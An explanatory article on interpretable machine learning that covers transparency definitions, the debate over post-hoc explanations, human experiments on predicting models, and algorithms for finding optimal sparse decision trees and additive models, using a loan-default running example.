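# Machine learning that people can predict and check, and what it costs in accuracy

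## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to be easy to reason about?

In machine learning, a computer finds a rule for prediction from past examples, so a person doesn't have to write it. A bank that wants to know which applicants will fail to repay a loan might start from a table of 10,000 old loans. Each row describes one borrower (income, debts, late payments, time in the present job), and the last column records whether that borrower defaulted. The *learner* is the procedure that turns this table into a *model*, which takes a new applicant's details and outputs "default" or "repay". Models range from rules that fit on an index card to tens of thousands of branching questions. Researchers have long tried to build learners whose models a person can predict, check or at least rely on within limits, and they disagree about how much accuracy they have to give up to do so.

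### The basic vocabulary

A model's *training error* is the share of the 10,000 old loans that it gets wrong. Its *test error* is the share it gets wrong among loans the learner never saw, which is the number the bank cares about. A model that memorises the table has a training error of zero but may do no better than guessing on new applicants. This is called *overfitting*, which means the model has learned accidents of the sample along with the pattern.

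How badly a learner can overfit depends on its *hypothesis class*, the set of models it may choose from. Take all lists of three if-then rules that use a menu of 100 yes-or-no conditions, which the bank settles before it looks at the data. Each rule has 100 possible conditions and two possible predictions, and the closing "otherwise" has two predictions, so the class holds at most 100³ × 2⁴, or 16 million, models. That sounds like a lot, but only the logarithm matters. If the n training loans are independent draws from one source and the class has N members, a standard bound (it follows from Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true error of every model in the class within

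√[ (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ]

of its training error, with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this comes to about 3.2 percentage points. If the best list gets 12% of the old loans wrong, the bank can expect to get at most about 15% of new ones wrong. The same sum for an ensemble of 500 trees with 63 questions each comes out above 100%, which is no bound at all. Such ensembles often predict very well. This particular argument just can't promise it in advance, and the bank has to measure it on loans it held back.

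*PAC learning* (short for "probably approximately correct") studies guarantees of this kind, in which the learner, with high probability over the sample, returns a model with small error. The *VC dimension* of a class of models is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *On Computable Learning of Continuous Features* (2021) recounts the theorem that, under broad technical conditions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The theorem does not cover computing time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Finding the smallest decision tree that fits a table is NP-hard, so a class can be learnable from few examples and still take impractically long to search in the worst case.

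All of this assumes that new applicants resemble the old ones. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produces later inputs. A recession can cause it, as can the applicants' own behavior. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people can request larger credit lines while spending as before, which improves their debt ratio, and with it their credit score, but not their ability to repay.

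### Four things a person may want

"Easy to reason about" can mean at least four things, and a model may have one of them without the others. Suppose that one learner returns this (invented) list:

1. If the applicant made three or more late payments in the past year, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if debts exceed 60% of yearly income, predict default.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has held the present job for under six months and wants more than a third of a year's income, predict default.

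Otherwise, predict repayment.

Another learner returns the ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a prediction, with each question depending on the last answer. Each of these trees uses six questions about an applicant, and the ensemble outputs whatever most of the trees predict.

A loan officer can follow the list to its output for any applicant in at most three checks, and can see that, say, marital status plays no part. The ensemble applies 3,000 of its 31,500 checks to each applicant. Each check is as simple as a rule in the list, but nobody can keep them all in mind. The list is a *readable model*, which means a person can inspect and follow its whole rule (the literature says "inherently interpretable"). The ensemble is a *black box*, which means its rule is too large or tangled for that.

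Someone who doesn't want to read the model may still want a *contract*, a guarantee about its behaviour under stated conditions on the input. For example, if two applicants differ only in their late payments, the one with more of them never gets the better prediction. The list satisfies this contract because late payments appear only in rule 1. The ensemble also satisfies it if the learner accepts only trees that do, since the majority vote preserves this property. The bank can then rely on the contract without reading any of the trees. The list is easy to read, but it comes with no guarantee about how many defaults it will miss in a recession.

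A *certificate* is a checkable proof that a promise holds for a given model or prediction. Say an applicant's stated income may be off by 5%, and the bank asks whether that could overturn a prediction of "repay". With the list, a person can work this out quickly with simple arithmetic. With the ensemble, a program can check each tree and mark those where some income in that range leads to "default". If it marks 230 of the 500, the vote cannot flip, and anyone can rerun the count to confirm this. If it marks 270, the vote may or may not flip, because there may be no single income for which enough of those trees predict "default". Certificates for large models often work like this, in that a successful check proves the promise holds but a failed one doesn't show whether it does.

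Finally, a person may want to know when the learner can't predict reliably. *Abstention* means declining to predict on an input, or passing it to a person or another model. The list does this badly because its last line predicts "repay" for everyone the three rules miss, including kinds of applicant who never appeared in the old table, and doesn't mark those predictions as uncertain. With the 500 trees, the bank can at least send an applicant to a human whenever the vote is closer than 300 to 200. That will catch some of the hard cases, but trees trained on the same table can also agree about an applicant who resembles no one in it.

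### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. *Decomposability* requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm itself. For linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution even on a dataset nobody has seen yet. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

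A weighted sum of 200 columns is therefore hard to simulate but decomposable, as long as the weight on late payments can be read as the strength of their association with default. That reading is fragile, because a weight can depend on which other columns are in the table. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the table also has columns for old age, infancy and weak immunity. He concluded that no family of models is inherently readable, since a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Simulatability also depends on whether a person has to follow the whole model or a single prediction. A tree with thousands of nodes is too big to take in, but one applicant's path through it may be a dozen questions long.

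Later writers have used Lipton's terms loosely. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) presents the kinds as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. A list of three rules over columns with names like V17 is easy to simulate, but its parts mean nothing to the reader, and the algorithm that learned it may have no guarantees. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies algorithmic transparency to the procedure a model follows to reach an output. A nearest-neighbour model therefore qualifies, because it finds the most similar past borrower and copies that borrower's outcome.

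The labels matter when one reads benchmarks, because a loan officer could do very different things with models that all count as interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) puts decision trees under simulatability, linear models and generalized additive models (which add up one curve per column) under decomposability, and nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency. Simulatability at least suggests a direct test, which is to give people inputs and see whether they can work out the output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that this test has no agreed protocol. Its own survey used multiple-choice questions about what a formula would return.

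### Readable models and explanations after the fact

A bank that prefers its ensemble of 500 trees can still try to explain the ensemble's decisions afterwards, commonly by fitting a second, small model to its outputs and presenting that model as the explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such explanations must be wrong in some cases. If the small model always matched the ensemble, the bank would not need the ensemble. If it matches on 90% of applicants, then for the other 10% it explains a decision the ensemble did not make, and the explanation does not show which applicants those are.

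Two models can make the same predictions from different columns, so matching outputs is not enough either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can mimic one that doesn't, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. Similarly, a small model of the bank's ensemble might use an applicant's postcode even though postcode was not one of the ensemble's inputs.

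A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot disagree with the model. Rudin gives a real example, about as long as the loan list, that a learning algorithm found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for males aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

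Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong holds for small models that stand in for a whole black box, but not for every statement about a black box. For example, the bank can verify the statement "With 1,000 dollars less debt you would have qualified" exactly by running the ensemble on the altered row. Rudin instead objects to such statements because the smallest sufficient change varies from person to person, and because knowing it does little to help an officer weigh facts that are missing from the table. Lipton sees an advantage in explaining decisions afterwards, since the bank gives up no predictive performance, but he warns that tuning explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible but misleading ones.

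### Steinhardt's programme

On his Stanford page, Jacob Steinhardt gave his main interest as designing machine learning algorithms "that are reliable and easy for humans to reason about". The three directions he listed come closer to certificates, contracts and abstention, and do not include readable models. In his June 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, he had already distinguished the difficulty of understanding a model's inner workings from the difficulty of predicting when it will work. He also called learned models fragile, citing a classifier that identifies names in text, whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on a superficially similar one.

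In the first direction, provable security, researchers try to build systems that are safe against every attack under a stated threat model, not just those already tried. For example, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) computes an upper bound on the error that any attack of limited strength could cause in a small image classifier.

The work on contracts grew out of a more ambitious hope for formal verification, which proves that a program meets a written specification. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), Steinhardt described the contracts that computer scientists could then verify as specific and low-level, such as a number staying within a range. Nobody had the mathematical tools to write down complicated contracts about the real world. In Imbue's June 2021 podcast *Jacob Steinhardt,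 UC Berkeley*, he recalled turning from specifications to the more modest question of whether the user knows when the system ought to work. Machine learning's usual contract is that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. He called this contract very stringent and also non-local, meaning that no single applicant's row of data can show whether it holds.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) relies on a narrower condition. Suppose the columns in the bank's data fall into three groups that are independent of one another given whether the borrower defaults. Then how often the three groups point to the same outcome provides information about the model's error. Under some further conditions, the bank can estimate that error on a very different population of applicants before it knows whether any of them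 default.

The third direction concerns inference, the work of computing an answer from a model. A loan has two possible outcomes, but a line of speech has far too many possible transcripts to check, so a program examines a few and often reports high confidence in the best of them. Steinhardt wanted algorithms that detect when their resources are insufficient and lower their confidence to match. *Reified Context Models* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2015) presents a method that keeps a coarse account of all the outputs it cannot examine closely, which lets a system pass doubtful cases to a person. Limited resources also constrain learning, and *Memory, Communication, and Statistical Queries* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager, 2016) studies what a learner can do with little memory or communication.

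In the Imbue podcast, Steinhardt said the inference work was badly timed, because deep learning had mostly removed the search problem by building sentences word by word. In the last two years of his doctorate, he moved to studying how to learn from data that an adversary may have corrupted. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes his more recent project as building AI systems that help to understand other AI systems.

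### Why accuracy may suffer

Each of the four properties narrows what the learner may return, and this can raise error. The best three-rule list cannot have a lower training error than the best model in a larger class that contains every such list. A contract excludes all models that break it, possibly including the one that fits the old loans best, and a learner that must supply certificates has to favour models it can prove something about. Abstention lowers *coverage*, the share of applicants who get a prediction, and leaves the rest to someone who may also be wrong. A narrower class can still have lower error on new loans, because the possible gap between training error and true error shrinks with the class. Whether it does depends on the data. The statistician Leo Breiman held that accuracy and simplicity conflict, while Rudin calls it a myth that they must conflict, especially for tables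 with meaningful columns.

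## Can people predict a readable model and catch its errors?

Someone who gives up accuracy for a readable model usually hopes that people will be better able to predict its outputs and notice its errors. Experiments with people support the hope about prediction for very small models. But lay readers have caught large errors no better with a readable model than without one, and sometimes worse.

### Pricing apartments with visible or hidden weights

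In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in all, and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Lay people recruited online estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the apartment's features and the model's price.

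The researchers chose the weights and the apartments so that the two models gave the same price for every apartment but one. Differences in behaviour therefore came from what people saw, and not from how good the model was. In the opening experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. For twelve new apartments they then guessed what the model would say, saw its price, and gave a price of their own. A comparison group had no model. These are the average gaps for the ten ordinary apartments in the test:

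| What participants saw | Guess of the model's price vs. the model's price | Own price vs. the model's price | Own price vs. true price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
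| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the two weights cut people's error in simulating the model by about a third. Seeing eight weights didn't help, and people who saw them simulated the model worse than any other group, though the researchers singled out that group only after looking at the data. The result is awkward for much of the literature, which counts a weighted sum of eight columns as readable.

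Being able to predict the small model did not lead people to follow it more closely. Their own prices were about as far from the model's as those of people who saw eight features and no weights. This made their prices less accurate, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the average participant in every group. Still, people who saw any version of the model did much better than people who saw none.

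The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's errors. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however small the apartment, so it badly overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers expected people who saw the weights to correct this better. Instead, those groups priced the apartment higher, at $1.38 to $1.48 million on average, compared with $1.25 to $1.36 million for the groups with hidden weights. That apartment was invented, so it had no true price. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people made larger errors on it when they could see the weights. People with no model did best on it. Goldstein and colleagues then divided all the prices by ten, in case Manhattan prices had confused people from elsewhere, and found much the same pattern with 750 new participants.

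### Information overload

In the next experiment, 999 people priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and then revised their prices. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model, as a share of the initial gap:

weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

Again, people followed the small model with visible weights no more closely than the other models. But this time, seeing the weights did not make them worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

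Goldstein and colleagues considered two explanations. One was information overload, in which the numbers on the screen distract people from the odd apartment. People who had already priced the apartment themselves would have looked at it properly. The other was that people anchored on their own guess of the model's price, which was still on the screen in the earlier experiments when they set their final price. People who could simulate the model well had guessed high, while those who couldn't see its weights had guessed lower because they wrongly assumed that it would allow for the strange layout.

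To separate these, the researchers recruited 800 more people, dropped the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half of the participants also saw a message that flagged unusual apartments as possible outliers. Without the message, people who saw the weights priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million, and those who didn't priced it at $1.32 million. With the message, both groups priced it at $1.27 million. For an even stranger apartment of 350 square feet, the message reduced the gap between the groups from $110,000 to $50,000, which was no longer statistically significant.

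Anchoring on a guess can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remained when people made no guess. Overload fits the results, but nobody recorded where people looked or what they were thinking, and it would be a little surprising if two weights and a constant overloaded anyone. Perhaps a visible sum makes a price look justified, and the warning would have countered that too.

### Rules, weights and partly wrong explanations

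People may find some readable forms easier than others. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared small decision trees with weighted sums as explanations of a neural network. The network sorted either wines or mushrooms into two types from six measurements, and 340 participants learned to predict its output. The types had neutral names so that participants couldn't rely on knowing which mushrooms are poisonous. Each participant saw a tree with two or three levels of questions, a sum with three or six weights, or a mixture of the two. They predicted the network's output in 40 trials, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. In another 40, they tried to flip the output by changing one measurement.

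With the tree in view, people correctly predicted the network's output for 78.7% of the mushrooms and 74.8% of the wines. From memory, they were right 63.9% of the time on both, where guessing would give 50%. The tree agreed with the network on 90% of the items, so anyone who just followed it would have scored about 90%. Another 300 recruits had failed the comprehension questions at the start, so these scores came from the better readers. They made these mistakes even though the tree had only three levels, which is about as small as a useful model gets.

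Neither trees nor weights were better overall. People did better with trees on the mushroom data when they could see the explanation (78.7% against 65.6%), but better with weights on the wine data when they worked from memory (72.3% against 63.9%). Flipping the model's output was much harder. On the wine data, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees.

In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud while doing these tasks, and their strategies may help explain why weights are easier to remember. Some students multiplied and added roughly, but others ignored the numbers and noted only whether each measurement looked high or low and which way it pushed the answer. This shortcut does not work for a tree, because a reader who forgets one threshold may take the wrong branch. Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated readers who choose among such strategies by weighing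 expected accuracy against time. The simulation matched human accuracy closely across twelve prediction conditions (a correlation of 0.91), but only after it was fitted to each participant, so new kinds of explanation still need to be tested on people.

The trees and sums in that study approximated a network and sometimes gave different answers from it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the error in an explanation directly. The 200 participants saw wavy line charts. A simulated AI had put each chart in class A if one short stretch of the line had a peak and in class B if it had a dip. A coloured overlay marked the stretch, but in three of the four groups it was shifted sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's choices on 20 more without feedback.

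| Overlay on the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The study was too small to show whether the drop from 100% to 85% is real. At 70% and below, people did little better than guessing, and no one got more than three quarters right. This partly supports Rudin's worry about explanations that only roughly match a black box. But an overlay is a weaker aid than a readable model, because it shows only which areas the AI relied on, and the reader still has to work out the rule.

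Some people also predicted the AI well without correctly naming its rule. With a fully correct overlay, 23 people got at least 80% of the charts right, but only 12 of them named peaks and dips when asked what the AI used. Nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. Even so, a good score on a simulatability test doesn't prove that a person could explain the model to a colleague. Asking people whether they understand gives even weaker evidence. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with correct overlays.

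### Language models as stand-in readers

Experiments like these need dozens or hundreds of people per condition, so some researchers now give the explanations to a language model and measure how well it predicts the black box. They can also use these scores to guide an automated search for new readable models. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) that the language model can score highly without using the explanation.

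The experiments used text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. A small open-weight language model read a description of the task, some texts with the classifier's outputs, and various kinds of explanations. It then predicted the classifier's outputs on new texts. The classifier had got half of these new texts wrong, so a reader that ignored the classifier and always gave the true answer would score 50%.

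With only the task description and the class names, and no examples or explanations, the language model scored above 70% on several datasets. To do so, it must have made at least 40% of the classifier's own mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both. Explanations added little. One method described the class "dentist" with words like "scholarship" and "professor", another with "dentistry" and "teeth", and the two had the same average score on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Three of the four language models improved slightly with explanations, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with them. The clearest gains came on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the language model could not guess the answer so easily. Poché and colleagues conclude only that explanations change few predictions, not that they go unused.

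Renaming the classes "Class 1" and "Class 2", much as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did for their human participants, is an obvious remedy, but then an explanation can score highly by revealing which class is which. Poché and colleagues wrote a dummy explanation that only stated the real name of each class, and it beat every genuine method they tested. They recommend including such a dummy in every test of this kind, along with more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

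The same shortcut could affect tests on tabular data. A language model given the bank's three-rule list might predict the list's outputs fairly well just from the fact that people who pay late tend to default.

### Faults that experts found by reading

The best-known case in favour of reading models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), recount, neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a kind of weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived.)

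Another learner in the project returned readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from patients with asthma.

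The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to repair it, but could not tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care and looked safe for the same reason. The team chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma.

Testing the model on patients held back from training would not have exposed this fault. Those patients had received the same intensive care, so the asthma pattern made the model look more accurate. Finding the fault required someone who knew that asthma is dangerous.

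Caruana and colleagues later fitted a generalized additive model with 56 terms to one of the old datasets. A doctor could view each term as a graph, and the model's AUC of 0.857 was slightly above that of the black boxes they tried. The asthma effect appeared again, along with lower risks for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these had the same cause as the asthma effect but had not confirmed it. An odd flat stretch in the heart rate graph led them to discover that the data held no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had recorded all normal values as zero. An expert can delete or redraw a faulty graph without refitting the rest of the model.

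The asthma term is a fault only for some uses of the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, who want to know how patients will fare under the care they normally get. It needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment.

This kind of reading gets harder as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that added most to the patient's risk, rather than going through all of them.

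Rudin's main example is a project with the power company Con Edison, which wanted to know which of Manhattan's tens of thousands of manholes were most likely to catch fire or explode. Much of the data was messy written repair tickets. In Stats + Stories' *Rage Against the Machine Learning*, Rudin recalled that feeding the raw data to a black box didn't work. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that profiled each manhole for the company's experts, whose feedback helped the team remove outliers and features that only seemed predictive. According to AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022), in a test on unseen data, acting on the top 10% of the ranked list could have prevented up to 44% of the incidents. The team had tried models from the most basic to the most powerful and found no difference in performance.

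The manhole project is weaker evidence for readable models than the pneumonia case. The experts needed features they understood and a way to look up individual manholes, and a black-box model's ranking could have come with both.

### Auditing a model and checking a prediction

These cases don't contradict the apartment experiments. They became known because someone found a fault, and the people who reported them also built the models. Nobody counted the faults that readers missed. The experiments included a count of misses, but the participants were lay people who priced apartments one at a time in a short session and were paid at most $2.50. No one asked them to look for flaws in the model. The pneumonia team could examine the asthma rule once for all patients, and had the time and medical knowledge to ask why it was there.

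In the apartment study, Goldstein and colleagues saw from the weights that their model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the traps. Participants saw the same $350,000 bathroom weight on their screens and missed its significance, even though they knew enough about apartments to mark the price down once a message pointed out the odd layout. That suggests the task mattered at least as much as the expertise. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would plant known faults in a model and compare how many specialists find them by reading it with how many find them when they can only try out inputs.

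The evidence supports having someone who knows lending read the bank's whole list of rules before anyone uses it. It gives little reason to expect that loan officers will catch bad predictions just because the list is on their screens. Goldstein and colleagues suggest warning people when a case looks unusual, asking for their own estimate before they see the model's, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

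## How are small readable models found, and why is it costly?

Finding a small, readable model that predicts well can take far more computing than training a large black box. A tree with only a few questions needs each one to be well chosen, whereas an ensemble of 500 trees can still predict well despite a bad question in one tree, because the other trees outvote it.

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, state the task for trees as minimising one number:

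objective = share of training rows the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

A leaf is an end point of the tree, where the tree outputs a prediction, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each leaf. If the bank sets λ to 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects the predictions for more than 1% of the old loans.

Small readable models are hard to find because there are so many candidates. With only 20 yes-or-no columns and at most four questions in a row, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees (cited in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026). Most software therefore doesn't search through them. CART, a method from 1984 that is still widely used, is *greedy*. It picks the single question that best separates defaulters from repayers, splits the table on the answer, and repeats this within each part, without ever reconsidering an earlier question.

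### Twelve loans that mislead a greedy learner

Suppose some of the bank's borrowers, such as farmers, have seasonal incomes, and some borrowers repay once a year instead of monthly. In this invented table, borrowers default when their repayment schedule doesn't match the timing of their income.

| Seasonal income | Yearly repayment | Late payment before | Number of loans | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
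| yes | no | yes | 2 | default |
| yes | no | no | 1 | default |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | default |
| no | yes | no | 1 | default |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | repaid |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | repaid |
| no | no | yes | 1 | repaid |
| no | no | no | 2 | repaid |

Three of the six borrowers with seasonal incomes defaulted, and so did three of the other six, so the seasonal-income column is useless on its own. So is the repayment column. Late payment helps a little, since four of the six borrowers with a late payment defaulted, compared with two of the six without. A greedy learner therefore splits on late payment first. Within each half, neither of the other two columns helps on its own. Among the late payers, for example, two of the three with seasonal incomes defaulted, and so did two of the three without. The learner stops because no single further split improves its predictions.

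With λ = 0.05, the two trees compare as follows:

- Greedy tree (late payment only): 4/12 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.433
- Income first, then repayment: 0/12 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.200

No tree scores below 0.200 on this table. If the greedy learner had to keep splitting, it would eventually classify every loan correctly, but its tree would have eight leaves and score 0.400, because it would have to repeat the same two questions on both sides of the useless first one. If λ were above 1/6, however, the penalty for extra leaves would be so large that the best tree would be a single leaf that makes the same prediction for everyone.

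The mismatch rule is the smallest interesting case of *parity*, the function that is true when a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is hard for greedy learners because no single column helps predict the answer on its own.

### Proving that a tree is the best

*Branch and bound* finds the best tree without building all of them. The search keeps track of the best score so far, where lower is better. For each batch of trees it hasn't examined, it computes a lower bound, a number that no tree in the batch can score below. If the bound is no lower than the best score so far, the search skips the batch.

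Suppose the search has found the tree that scores 0.200 and next considers all trees whose first question is about late payment. This question sends six loans to each side. If a side ends there, it has one leaf and two errors, which add 0.217 to the score (0.05 + 2/12). If it is split by another question, it has at least two leaves, which add at least 0.10 even if every prediction is correct. Each side therefore adds at least 0.10, so the whole tree scores at least 0.200. Trees that start with late payment can at best tie with the one already found, so the search skips them all. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) describe this bound in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*.

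Identical rows give another bound. If two borrowers have the same answers in every column but only one defaulted, every possible tree gets one of them wrong. The learner can count these unavoidable errors before it starts searching.

GOSDT, the algorithm of Lin and colleagues, also avoids solving the same problem twice. Asking about income and then repayment leads to the same four groups of borrowers as asking in the opposite order. The best way to continue from a group depends only on which rows it contains, so GOSDT identifies each stored subproblem by its rows. An earlier algorithm, DL8.5, identified subproblems by the questions that led to them, so it sometimes solved the same problem several times. Whenever GOSDT tightens the bounds for a group, it also updates the bounds for the larger groups it came from, which often lets it skip more branches.

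GOSDT finishes when the lower bound for the whole table equals the best score found. This proves that no tree scores better on the training data, but not that the tree will do well on new loans. If the user stops it early, GOSDT reports the gap between the bound and the best score. CART doesn't report this gap, so its users can't tell how much better another tree could score.

Columns of numbers make the search much larger. If 10,000 borrowers all have different incomes, there are 9,999 places to cut the income column, and each cut acts as a separate yes-or-no column. Some programs rule out cuts between neighbouring borrowers who had the same outcome. On a dataset that Lin and colleagues constructed, this lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. GOSDT keeps every cut and saves work by using the fact that neighbouring cuts produce nearly the same groups.

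In the worst case, an exact search has to solve on the order of (2k)ᵈ subproblems, where k is the number of yes-or-no columns and d is the number of questions asked in a row. With 100 columns, that is about 8 million subproblems for three questions and 320 billion for five.

### Searching carefully only near the top

Babbar and colleagues found that in near-optimal trees, most questions near the leaves are ones a greedy learner would also choose. A greedy learner's serious mistakes happen near the top. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore tries all combinations of questions for the first few levels and completes each candidate greedily. Once it has chosen the top of the tree, it replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones.

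A faster version, LicketySPLIT, tries every column as the first question, completes each tree greedily, and keeps the first question whose completed tree scores best. It then repeats this on each side. This works on the twelve loans, where starting with income leads the greedy completion to repayment next and a score of 0.200, while starting with late payment leads to 0.433. The running time grows with k²d² instead of (2k)ᵈ. For k = 100 columns and d = 5 questions in a row, that is 250,000 compared with 320 billion, ignoring constants and the number of rows.

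Babbar and colleagues report that these algorithms often ran over 100 times faster than others, with little loss in accuracy. They also prove that on some data SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate while a greedy learner barely beats guessing. But looking one question ahead isn't always enough. If default depended on three columns in the way it depends on two here, the two columns left after any first question would again look useless separately, and LicketySPLIT could miss the pattern. SPLIT would find it by searching the top two levels.

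PRAXIS (Heile and colleagues, 2026) collects nearly all the near-optimal trees instead of just one. It decides whether to explore a first question further by running a modified LicketySPLIT and checking how good the resulting tree is. This is much faster than finding the best tree for every first question, but the resulting tree may be worse than the best one that starts with that question, so PRAXIS can discard a branch that contains good trees. *ArborEnum* (2026) adapts LicketySPLIT to columns of numbers.

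*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) aims for better trees than CART's on large tables where exact search is too slow, although a deep tree may no longer be readable. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) addresses the problem of stopping a search early. Many exact methods that solve subproblems one at a time then return an incomplete or lopsided tree, which can be worse than a greedy one.

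### Adding up one curve per column

Decision trees describe gradual effects clumsily. If the risk of default falls until age 50 and then rises, a tree needs several questions about age to capture the pattern. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, give a small example where an ordinary tree needs six questions, but two are enough if each question can use a curve over one column instead of a single cut.

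A generalized additive model (GAM) has no questions, only curves. For the bank, it would be

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where p is the predicted chance of default and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one column, and the second sum covers the few pairs of columns that get a joint term. A loan officer can view each curve as a graph and each pair term as a heatmap. To make a prediction, the model looks up each value and adds the results.

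The explainable boosting machine is a widely used learner for these models. It starts with a flat curve for each column. For the first column, it fits a tiny tree that uses only that column to predict the model's current errors. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output, perhaps a hundredth, to the column's curve. Then it does the same for the next column, and cycles through all the columns for thousands of rounds. Because the steps are so small, the order of the columns makes little difference. At the end, the learner combines each column's trees into a single graph.

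This saves the bank computing time because each round visits every column only once, which avoids the long search needed to find a small tree. But the bank's experts have more to read, since a table with 100 columns gives 100 graphs.

Choosing the pairs requires some searching again, because 100 columns form 4,950 pairs. In 2013, Lou, Caruana and colleagues published FAST, a quick way to rank them. For each pair, FAST leaves the single curves as they are and cuts each of the two columns once, which sorts the borrowers into four boxes. It then measures how much of the remaining squared error adding a separate constant in each box would remove, and keeps the cuts that remove the most. The learner takes the highest-ranked pairs and fits them by boosting, as before.

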